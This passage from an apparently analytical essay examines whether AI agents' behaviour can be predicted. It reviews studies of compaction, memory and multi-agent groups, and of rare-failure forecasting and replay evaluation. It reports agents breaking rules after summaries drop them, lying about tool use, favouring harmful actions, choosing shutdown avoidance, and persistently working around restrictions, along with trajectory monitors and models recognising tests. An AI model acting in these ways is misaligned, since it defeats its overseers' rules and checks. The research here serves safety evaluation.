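Few long-running agents keep their whole history in the context. The scaffold summarizes it, saves parts of it for later tasks or passes parts of it to other agents. In the coding example, a memory note and a second agent's message reached the model as ordinary lines of text, as step 2 of the argument requires. But something, often another call to a model, had to write, keep and select those lines.

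| | What the system writes | What it keeps | How it selects | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the history | The summary and the original request | The whole summary goes into every later call | The request, the summary and any newer turns |
| Stored memory | A record of a finished task, or a lesson from it | Records that pass a rule for adding and deleting | Similarity to the new task | The new task, with a few old records as examples |
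| Messages | A reply or report to another agent | As much of the exchange as each agent's memory holds | A rule for who talks to whom | Other agents' words beside the agent's own history |

### How a summary replaces the history

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a typical procedure for compaction. The scaffold adds an instruction to summarize to a context that holds the original request and the history so far, and the model writes a summary. The scaffold then deletes the history, so the next call receives only the request and the summary. Some scaffolds do this when the context is nearly full, and others do it at fixed intervals, such as whenever the history fills 30% of the window.

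Neither trigger depends on what the model is doing. In one test, Qwen3-4B worked on olympiad-style mathematics problems through 12 rounds of compaction. Its answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. The model kept working after each summary and might have changed some answers anyway, so these counts don't measure how much the summaries lost. Accuracy rose from 38.9% without compaction to 41.4% with it, but the runs with compaction used nearly three times as many tokens. When the scaffold instead prompted the model at intervals to decide, using a checklist, whether to summarize, accuracy reached 45.5% with slightly more tokens.

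A summary can also add something false. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from one user of Claude Code. A script displayed two results on the screen but hit a time limit before saving them. The summary recorded both as completed. A later session, using a different version of the model, accepted them without checking the output file, which contained no successful results. One user's account can't establish how often this happens.

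### A rule that drops out of the summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what happens when the lost text is a rule. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect. Seven models attempted nine of these tasks three times each. With the full history in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

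Chen kept the summaries short, which makes losses more likely. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300 in a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7%. But the main test compacted each history only once, and violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

The damage also depended on where the rule was. Chen put the same company policies in four places and ran three models on each version.

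| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message was safe because the scaffold did not compact it. Some agent frameworks guarantee this, but not for a policy that the agent reads from a file or that a user states in conversation.

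Five of the nine tasks involved arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit. The other four involved safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the policies and 6 for the safety norms. The ratio of 8.3 is uncertain, since 6 points corresponds to only about five violations in 84 runs, but a large difference is expected. Training has built the safety norms into the weights, which compaction does not change, whereas the spending limit exists only in the context.

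Chen then edited a summary directly. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, 60% of runs had violations when the summary left out the rule, and none did when the rule was put back into the same summary. A scaffold that re-inserted the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Three models tested on permitted requests still carried out 99% of them, so the agents were not simply refusing more often.

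Like the corrected histories in the running-sum experiment, this is good evidence for step 2. If the model had retained the rule outside the context, it should have kept obeying it after the text disappeared. If compaction had harmed the agent in some way besides deleting the rule, restoring the rule alone should not have brought violations back to zero.

The same experiment shows that testing only the model can mislead. No model broke the rule while it was in view, so that test could not distinguish GLM-5.1 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although their violation rates differed by 59 percentage points after compaction. GLM-5.1's good result also did not carry over to other scaffolds. With the summarizing component of LangMem, a published memory toolkit, it broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs.

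In a further test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Each figure below is the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The table supports Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure, but not the further conclusion that the agent does not. GLM's summaries protected all three agents, but with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Anyone who had tested GLM only with its own summaries would have credited the agent's caution for a result that came from the summaries.

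Both halves of the failure are still model behaviors, and a researcher could measure them one call at a time. The researcher would measure how often a model's summary drops the rule, and how often an agent given such a summary does the forbidden thing. In 81 compacted runs that several other models judged, 63 summaries had dropped the rule. Agents violated the rule in 40% of those 63 runs and in none of the other 18, so the overall violation rate was 0.78 × 0.40, or about 31%. To calculate that rate in advance, however, the researcher would have to know that this scaffold compacts, that it puts rules where compaction can delete them, and how much room it gives the summary.

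Testing the agent with no rule may not be enough. DeepSeek did what the rule forbids in 37% of runs when the rule had never been stated, compared with 59% after compaction. Chen suggests that a summary that describes the pending task but omits the rule can be worse than never stating the rule. The difference is six runs out of 27, so it could be chance.

A scaffold can also shorten the history without a summary. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, describe a scaffold in which the model labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and lists which explorations each action relied on. When space runs out, an ordinary program deletes old actions first, since their effects survive in the files. It never deletes the user's messages or the instructions at the start. Because no model writes a summary, this step cannot introduce an invented result, and a researcher who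 has the labels can work out from the code what the next context will contain. But the model writes the labels, and a wrong one can cause the program to delete text the agent still needs. The agent could also lose the text of a policy it had read from a file, because the program may strip the contents of files and keep only the agent's description of what it learned.

### A rule that stays but weakens

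Keeping a rule in the context doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models, and the rules never left the context. The agent investigated a fault on a website and, at the second turn, read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report, which a program checked against the rules.

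The main result comes from one model, Mistral Large 3. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. The policy file was still there, so deletion can't explain the decline.

The title is broader than the data support. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models, with about 30 trials per percentage, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, followed the rules almost perfectly throughout. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher. Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 had to end every response with a particular tag but did so in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gamage also used formatting rules as a stand-in for security rules, and notes that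 nobody has yet tested whether a ban on revealing passwords weakens at the same rate.

Length is only part of the explanation. In a second version of the test, the scaffold added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. In a third, it added equally elaborate descriptions with neutral content. Gamage ran the third version on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The cloud-related content accounted for 62% of the extra failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama, even though the neutral descriptions were somewhat longer. Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, so these results don't establish what caused Mistral's decline.

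Gamage prefers the explanation that the rule has less influence on each new token as the context grows. Another possible explanation is that the model may be copying its own earlier responses. Every past response that contains an incident number gives it an example to copy, but obeying a ban gives it none, and a bulleted list written at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16. This would be a form of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. A test with corrected histories could separate the two explanations, but Gamage leaves it to future work.

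Gamage also recommends repeating the rules at intervals but reports no tests of this. Chen's success with re-inserted rules came in contexts that compaction had just shortened, so it may not carry over to a conversation of 35,000 tokens. Knowing that a rule is in the context is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will follow it.

### Records from earlier tasks

Stored memory carries text from one task into later ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a rule decides, after each task, whether the scaffold stores the task and the agent's solution. When a new task arrives, the scaffold finds the most similar stored tasks and puts them in the context, with their solutions, as examples to follow.

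Xiong and colleagues gave agents the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini, and the same starting memory, and varied only the rule for adding records. The table shows the share of tasks the agents got right.

| What the scaffold stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
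| Only correct solutions | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the hospital tasks, identical models scored 13% and 39% because their memories held different records. The agents tended to copy, so the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more its solution resembled the stored solution. A wrong solution in memory could therefore reappear as an example and lead to another wrong solution, which the scaffold also stored. The rule of storing only correct solutions had an unusual advantage, because the researchers checked each solution against the right answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The scaffold still acted only through the context, but this check let it add knowledge that the model didn't have.

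Deleting a bad record may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, consider agents that draw general lessons from their past runs. A mistaken lesson leads to mistaken actions, which the scaffold records. Even if someone deletes the lesson, a later call may infer it again from the recorded actions. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove it.

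They also compared different kinds of memory with the model's weights fixed. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 41.6% of the time with records of past runs, 42.7% with lessons and 33.3% with both. For Gemma-4-31B on science tasks, both together worked better than either alone. Their own design keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

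Memory can change what an agent is willing to do, as well as how well it performs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair ordinary bugs for three rounds and write down strategies for itself. They then tested it on requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The weights were the same both times. The study compared a full set of strategies with no added text, so it doesn't show whether the advice itself lowered the refusal rate or whether any long text about coding would have.

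In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand. Some described a service agent whose past refunds had earned good feedback. The researchers tested whether a model would favor the action with the best record even when it harmed the customer or the company, and several leading models did so in more than 60% of cases. The prepared contexts exposed the problem without a long agent run, but the researchers had to think of the misleading memory first.

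### Copies of one model in a group

When agents exchange messages, each one's outputs become part of the others' inputs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simple game played by a group of copies of one model. Two randomly chosen members each pick one of two words, and they gain points if the words match or lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters. Nobody tells the group to agree, but groups usually settle on one word.

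The word a group settles on can differ from the one a single agent prefers. A Llama agent with an empty memory leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet large enough groups always chose "African". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his".

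An invented case with two agents shows how neutral individuals can form a biased group. Both agents begin by choosing A or B with equal probability, and they stop once they match. After a mismatch, the agent that chose A repeats it 70% of the time, while the agent that chose B repeats it only 50% of the time. The next round then produces two As with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and two Bs with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 70% of the pairs that start with a mismatch end on A. Half of all pairs match in the first round, evenly split between A and B. The overall chance of settling on A is

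0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60

Both agents would appear perfectly neutral if tested with an empty memory. Their bias is in how they respond to a mismatch, which appears in the context only after another agent has produced an output.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) holds the models' weights fixed and varies who interacts with whom, what social history the agents keep and which models make up the population. Its central claim is that the network of contacts affects whether a population reaches consensus or splits into cliques.

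### Whether anyone can specify the inputs in advance

In a group, replacing one agent's model changes the contexts of other agents, even if their own models and scaffolds stay the same. The input distribution in step 4 therefore depends on the whole group, and a researcher cannot derive it from one agent's model and task alone. The earlier formula for dₜ still applies if the state s includes every agent's memory.

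Flint and colleagues did manage to work out the distribution for their game. They queried the model on every possible memory and recorded the probability of each word. They then simulated whole populations from this table without calling the model again, and the results closely matched those of groups of real language-model agents. For very large groups they used an equation. If xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

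rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j), summed over all states i and j

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability, taken from the table of the model's responses, that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The product xᵢxⱼ makes what each agent experiences depend on how common every other kind of memory is. The simulations agreed with the equation above a certain group size, which varied with the model and the words.

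This is the clearest success so far for the generous version of the prediction claim, since single calls and the rules of the game were enough to predict a group's behavior. As with a single agent, though, the calculation produced the input distribution rather than starting from it. Changing the group size could change that distribution, as the Llama groups show.

Even a correct distribution of contexts can fail to describe any single run. Suppose a small group of agents settles on the word A in half of its runs and on B in the other half. Across all the runs, half of the agents' late contexts are full of As and half are full of Bs, but the agents in any one run see only one kind. A researcher who sampled contexts from this distribution would learn how the model responds to both kinds, but not which word a particular group will use.

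Stored memory adds a further difficulty because the distribution of contexts may never settle. An agent's contexts on its 500th task depend on the records left by the first 499, and possibly on the order of those tasks. "Some input distribution" then has to mean the distribution at a given point, after a given sequence of tasks. That distribution is still well defined, so the reduction claim still holds, but a sample from the agent's first week may be a poor guide to its contexts in the tenth week.

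*Physics of Agents* (2026) runs about 10,000 communities of language-model agents to test whether the agents, their starting states and their network alone can predict how a group's opinions will develop. On subjective questions, the agents' conversations could produce a systematic ideological drift.

The table of responses was possible only because the game was so small. In each encounter, two agents each pick one of two words, so there are four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers five encounters can have 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories, plus 341 shorter ones at the start of the game. A program can query a model on all of them in an afternoon. When agents send each other paragraphs of free text, there are too many possible memories to list.

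## Whether so many possible inputs can be predicted or sampled

An ordinary agent has far more possible contexts than the agents in Flint and colleagues' word game. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of one million, there are 100,000 to the power of 1,000,000 different full contexts, or 10 to the power of 5,000,000. A critic of the prediction claim can argue that researchers will only ever test a tiny fraction of these, so they can't learn what the system will do by studying the model.

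The number of possible inputs is, by itself, little evidence that a model's behavior can't be predicted. A prompt of just 16 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possibilities, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet users predict every day how a chatbot will answer a one-sentence question. The model also usually responds sensibly, even though almost every context is new to it.

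Sampling doesn't depend on the size of the space either. If a researcher draws 10,000 contexts independently from the distribution an agent will face and measures how often some behavior occurs, the earlier bound from generalization theory, with only one candidate model, puts the measured rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 95%. The number of possible contexts doesn't appear in the formula, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a larger country. But an error of 1.4 points is too large to estimate the rate of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 cases, and the guarantee fails if the contexts come from a different distribution.

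When the sample isn't a perfect match, its usefulness depends on whether similar contexts produce similar behavior. There is some reason to expect that they do, because a network with a trillion weights can't store a separate response for each context and has to handle most of them by shared rules. But shared rules can still produce very different outputs from similar inputs. A hash function, a short program that turns a file into a fixed-length code, gives a completely different code if one letter of the file changes. Language models are usually less sensitive than that, but small differences between contexts can still matter. In Chen's edited summaries, a single missing rule changed the model's behavior, and even the order of the fields in a context can affect the output.

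### A language model as a general-purpose computer

Some contexts can make a model behave much like a computer running a program, and changing one character of a program can change everything it does. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an existing model with fixed weights can carry out any computation if ordinary software gives it an unlimited external memory. Without that memory, a model that accepts a limited length of text and always gives the same output for the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

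The proof uses a Turing machine, which consists of a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol, writes one, moves one cell left or right and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine, so it can run any program.

Schuurmans chose a universal machine with only 15 states and 2 symbols. A small scaffold stores the tape in a lookup table, along with one prompt for each state. Each prompt contains worked examples and an instruction, usually with an "if" condition. The scaffold inserts the current symbol into the current state's prompt and sends it to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B at temperature 0. If the machine is in state A and reads a 0, for instance, the correct output makes the scaffold write 0, move right and load the prompt for state B. To ensure that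 the scaffold didn't supply the computational power, Schuurmans restricted it to operations that a finite automaton could perform, such as finding and replacing text patterns.

Only 29 different prompts can occur in this system. Schuurmans tested the model on all of them, and it gave the correct output every time, which completed the proof. But the behavior was brittle. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans had to avoid "if-then-else" instructions because the model did not follow them reliably.

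The number of possible contexts is therefore a poor measure of how hard a system is to predict. In an afternoon, a researcher could learn exactly how this model responds to all 29 prompts. Those responses and the scaffold's code determine every later step, but predicting where a long run will end may still require going through it step by step.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, did without the external memory by putting the program in the prompt. They proved that there is a single transformer Γ, with a fixed number of weights, that can compute every computable function φ. For each function there is a prompt π such that

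readout(Γ(π · x)) = φ(x), for every input x

Here π · x is the prompt followed by the encoded input, Γ(π · x) is the text the transformer generates, and "readout" is a simple procedure that extracts the answer from that text. The same prompt works for every input, however long.

The prompt is a program in a very small language. Each instruction moves along one of two tapes, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction if the current symbol is a 0 (or a 1), or halts. The transformer, Γ, carries out one instruction at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, from which it can reconstruct both tapes. Γ can't have memorized the functions, because it is finite and there are infinitely many of them. The process is fairly efficient, since a program that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t steps of reasoning.

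Qiu and colleagues designed Γ's weights by hand instead of training it on text, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic and reasoning of unlimited length. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that a large language model can also simulate a universal Turing machine without external memory if there is no limit on how much it writes.

These results are about what some prompt can make a model do, and they don't show that a bug report or a customer's complaint has any such effect. A laptop is also a general-purpose computer, apart from its limited memory, yet its owner can usually predict what a word processor will do. But the results do count against the strictest version of the prediction claim, because someone who knew every weight in Γ but had not read the prompt could not tell which function the system would compute.

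### What no general method can decide

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicted, making the prediction wrong. Schuurmans's system can run any program, so no method can decide, for every possible starting memory, whether the system will ever reach its halt instruction. The same is true of many other questions about what it will eventually do, such as whether it will ever write a particular word.

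This rules out a single method that works for all such systems, but a researcher may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. For example, a scaffold that always stops after one output will halt whatever the model writes.

The proof also depends on runs with no limit on time or memory, but real agents have limits on turns, tokens and money. If a scaffold stops every run after 500 turns, anyone with a copy of the model, the scaffold and the environment can find out what a run does by simulating up to 500 turns. When the model samples its outputs at random, one simulation gives one possible run, and many simulations give approximate probabilities of different outcomes.

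That isn't enough to support the prediction claim, because simulating an agent means calling the model on each context in turn and carrying out its outputs. This amounts to running the system on a copy of its environment. For agents with limits, the practical question is therefore whether a researcher can predict a long run with much less work than the run itself takes.

### Behavior that only a simulation reveals

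Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives a philosophical account of systems that offer no such shortcut. Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's external conditions and the rules for its parts, but can be derived only by simulation.

The main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors becomes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbors survives, and all other cells die or stay dead. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows and scatters debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, within an area of 51 by 109 cells. Even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps to work out a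 weakly emergent property, though it would do so faster than we can.

If an agent's behavior is weakly emergent, the repaired reduction claim is true but the prediction claim is false. The rules for the agent's parts are the model's probabilities and the scaffold's code. Bedau counts chance events as external conditions, so an agent's external conditions include the random choice of each token as well as the user's requests and whatever the environment returns. Someone who knew all these conditions could reproduce a run exactly, but nobody knows them beforehand. Bedau accepts that such systems are predictable only "in principle".

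Nobody has proved that agents lack shortcuts. Bedau has no proof for the R pentomino either, but argues that such claims can have strong empirical support without one. Some properties of agents clearly do have shortcuts. A line of arithmetic gave the 65% success rate in the ten-tries example, and an equation predicted how very large groups would behave in Flint and colleagues' game. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular behavior is predictable than whether an agent as a whole is.

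Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition should also require a system's large-scale states to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a much shorter description can replace the full record. By that standard, a steady tendency to give up after three failed tests might count as emergent, but the exact wording of a thousand-turn transcript probably would not, even if running the system were the only way to discover it.

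A defender of the prediction claim can use this distinction to forecast how often something happens instead of what happens in each run. Bedau gives an example from the Game of Life. In general, nobody can tell whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, without running it. But anyone who runs many random grids can measure how often gliders appear and state a law that a random grid produces one with probability k. Bedau adds that observation is generally the only way to discover such laws. So the defender still needs a sample of contexts or runs, and a way to forecast behaviors too rare to appear in it.

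### Forecasting rare behaviors from a small sample

If 10,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% interval), or 300 failures in a million uses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test of that size. The method measures the probability p that each query produces a harmful output, rather than checking whether a single output is harmful. Many queries that look safe have a small but nonzero p. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the task is to forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

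They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then approximately

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. This is the same as assuming that −log p for the worst of n queries shrinks as a power of n. In the invented example below, −log p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

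| Number of queries | Highest p to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A test that sampled one output for each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful outputs. But a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that produces the harmful output about 10% of the time.

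The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These large errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute difference was below 0.02. It also matters for safety decisions that only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

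Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any of thousands of system prompts would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown, on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. They caution that the model might act differently in more open-ended situations than its answers suggest.

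The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. For a chatbot, last month's queries may be close enough to the ones it will receive in deployment. But an agent's context at turn 80 depends on its first 79 turns, in which small errors may have compounded. A developer could treat a whole task as the query, but would then have to run each task in full many times to estimate p.

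### Replaying recorded conversations

A company with a model already in use has recordings of many real contexts. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described tests, called "production evaluations", that are based on such recordings. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and its accuracy in detail.

One way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release is to take recent conversations between users and an old model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model checks the responses for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share with a given problem is the forecast rate for that problem. After release, the same grader measures the actual rate.

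In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior after the model's release, but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

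Replay was most useful when behavior changed between models. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

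The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Errors like this could come from old contexts or from differences between the test setup and the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The setup caused the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. So for ordinary chat, conversations with one model were a fairly good substitute for conversations with its successor.

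Forecasts based on much older conversations also worked to some extent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent models. Their forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates of misbehavior on average, which is good evidence that similar contexts tend to produce similar behavior. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, which contain few of the contexts where such misbehavior occurs.

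Models also have more trouble recognizing recorded contexts as tests than invented ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labeled standard benchmarks and safety tests as evaluations at least 98.9% of the time. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it, so results from invented contexts can be wrong even if the contexts seem realistic to a person.

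### Contexts the old model never reached

Replay tests the new model at points that the old model reached. Let d_old(c) and d_new(c) be how often context c occurs when each model is in use, and let b(c) be the probability that the new model misbehaves in that context. Then

replay forecast = Σ d_old(c) × b(c)

actual rate = Σ d_new(c) × b(c)

Both sums run over all contexts. They contain the same b(c), because both concern the new model, but they weight the contexts differently.

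Suppose a new model breaks a rule in 0.1% of ordinary contexts and in 5% of contexts where it has failed at something five times. The old model usually gave up after one failure, so only 0.1% of its recorded contexts contain five. The new model keeps trying, and 20% of its contexts do. Testing the new model on the old model's recorded contexts would then predict a violation rate of about 0.10%, but the actual rate would be 1.08%, about ten times as high. A larger sample helps only slowly, because 10,000 recorded contexts would include about ten with five failures, and those ten would produce half a violation on average. DAgger solved the corresponding problem in imitation learning by collecting states that the learner itself had reached.

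The difference seems to matter less in chat. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. In a chat, the user writes a large part of the context and can steer the conversation back on course. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls between user messages, and its own actions and their results then make up most of the context.

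To test the method on agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees working with Codex. They had the new model redo the last turn of each recording, including its tool calls. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could have caused the harm they were trying to forecast, so they had another model make up the tool results. That model could consult the original recording, a copy of the code from the time of the recording, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

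A third model then tried to tell the real turns from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

This is a promising way to test agents, but Williams and colleagues note that the original recording helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. The method also runs the model through many steps in a simulated environment rather than studying it through single calls. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that developers can run an agent safely before release than that they don't need to run it.

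### Failures that testing before use had missed

A month after its work on replay, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

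Replay would probably miss that kind of change, because recordings of models that stop at a restriction contain few contexts from after repeated attempts to get past it. OpenAI does not report failure rates or whether it had used replay in its evaluations, so the case can't show how well any particular method works. It is still an example of a developer failing to foresee important behavior despite having full access to a model, its scaffold and a large collection of tests.

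OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior. One case can't establish such a general claim, but the difference between d_old and d_new would lead us to expect this whenever a new model works in a new way.

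Other parts of the account are more favorable to prediction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training on this skill kept the new model aligned for longer. A researcher might have found that weakness using long prepared contexts, as Gamage did for formatting rules. OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use. So tests on particular situations can help predict later behavior, at least when the situations come from the model's own runs.

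To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not lead to the same misbehavior each time, because the model's outputs are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

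## What training-time science covers, and training inside the scaffold

Replaying recorded conversations and extrapolating rare failures both test a finished model. Training-time science would be more useful if it let a researcher predict an agent's behavior from the data, scale and optimization that produced its model. But most results in this field are averages over some collection of text, and the contexts in which agents work may be rare or absent there.

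### Averages over one distribution

The generalization bound given earlier assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. A program trained on daytime photographs can satisfy the bound and still fail on every photograph taken at night.

Scaling laws have the same limit, though it is less visible. In the law given earlier, L is the average error on held-out text, which comes from the same sources as the training text but was not used in training. Suppose 0.1% of this text resembles a coding agent's history, and one model's error is one unit higher than another's on those passages but the same elsewhere. On those passages, the first model typically gives the correct next token about a third as much probability as the second does, yet its L is only 0.001 higher. Two models can therefore have nearly the same L and behave very differently inside a scaffold.

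One formula shows how quickly a guarantee weakens. Let e(c) be the probability that the model makes an error in context c, and let d_train(c) and d_agent(c) be how often c occurs in training and in the agent's work. Then

Σ d_agent(c) × e(c) ≤ R × Σ d_train(c) × e(c)

where R is the largest value of d_agent(c) / d_train(c). The left side is the agent's error rate, and the sum on the right is the error rate on the training distribution. To derive the formula, write each d_agent(c) as its ratio to d_train(c) times d_train(c), then replace every ratio with the largest one.

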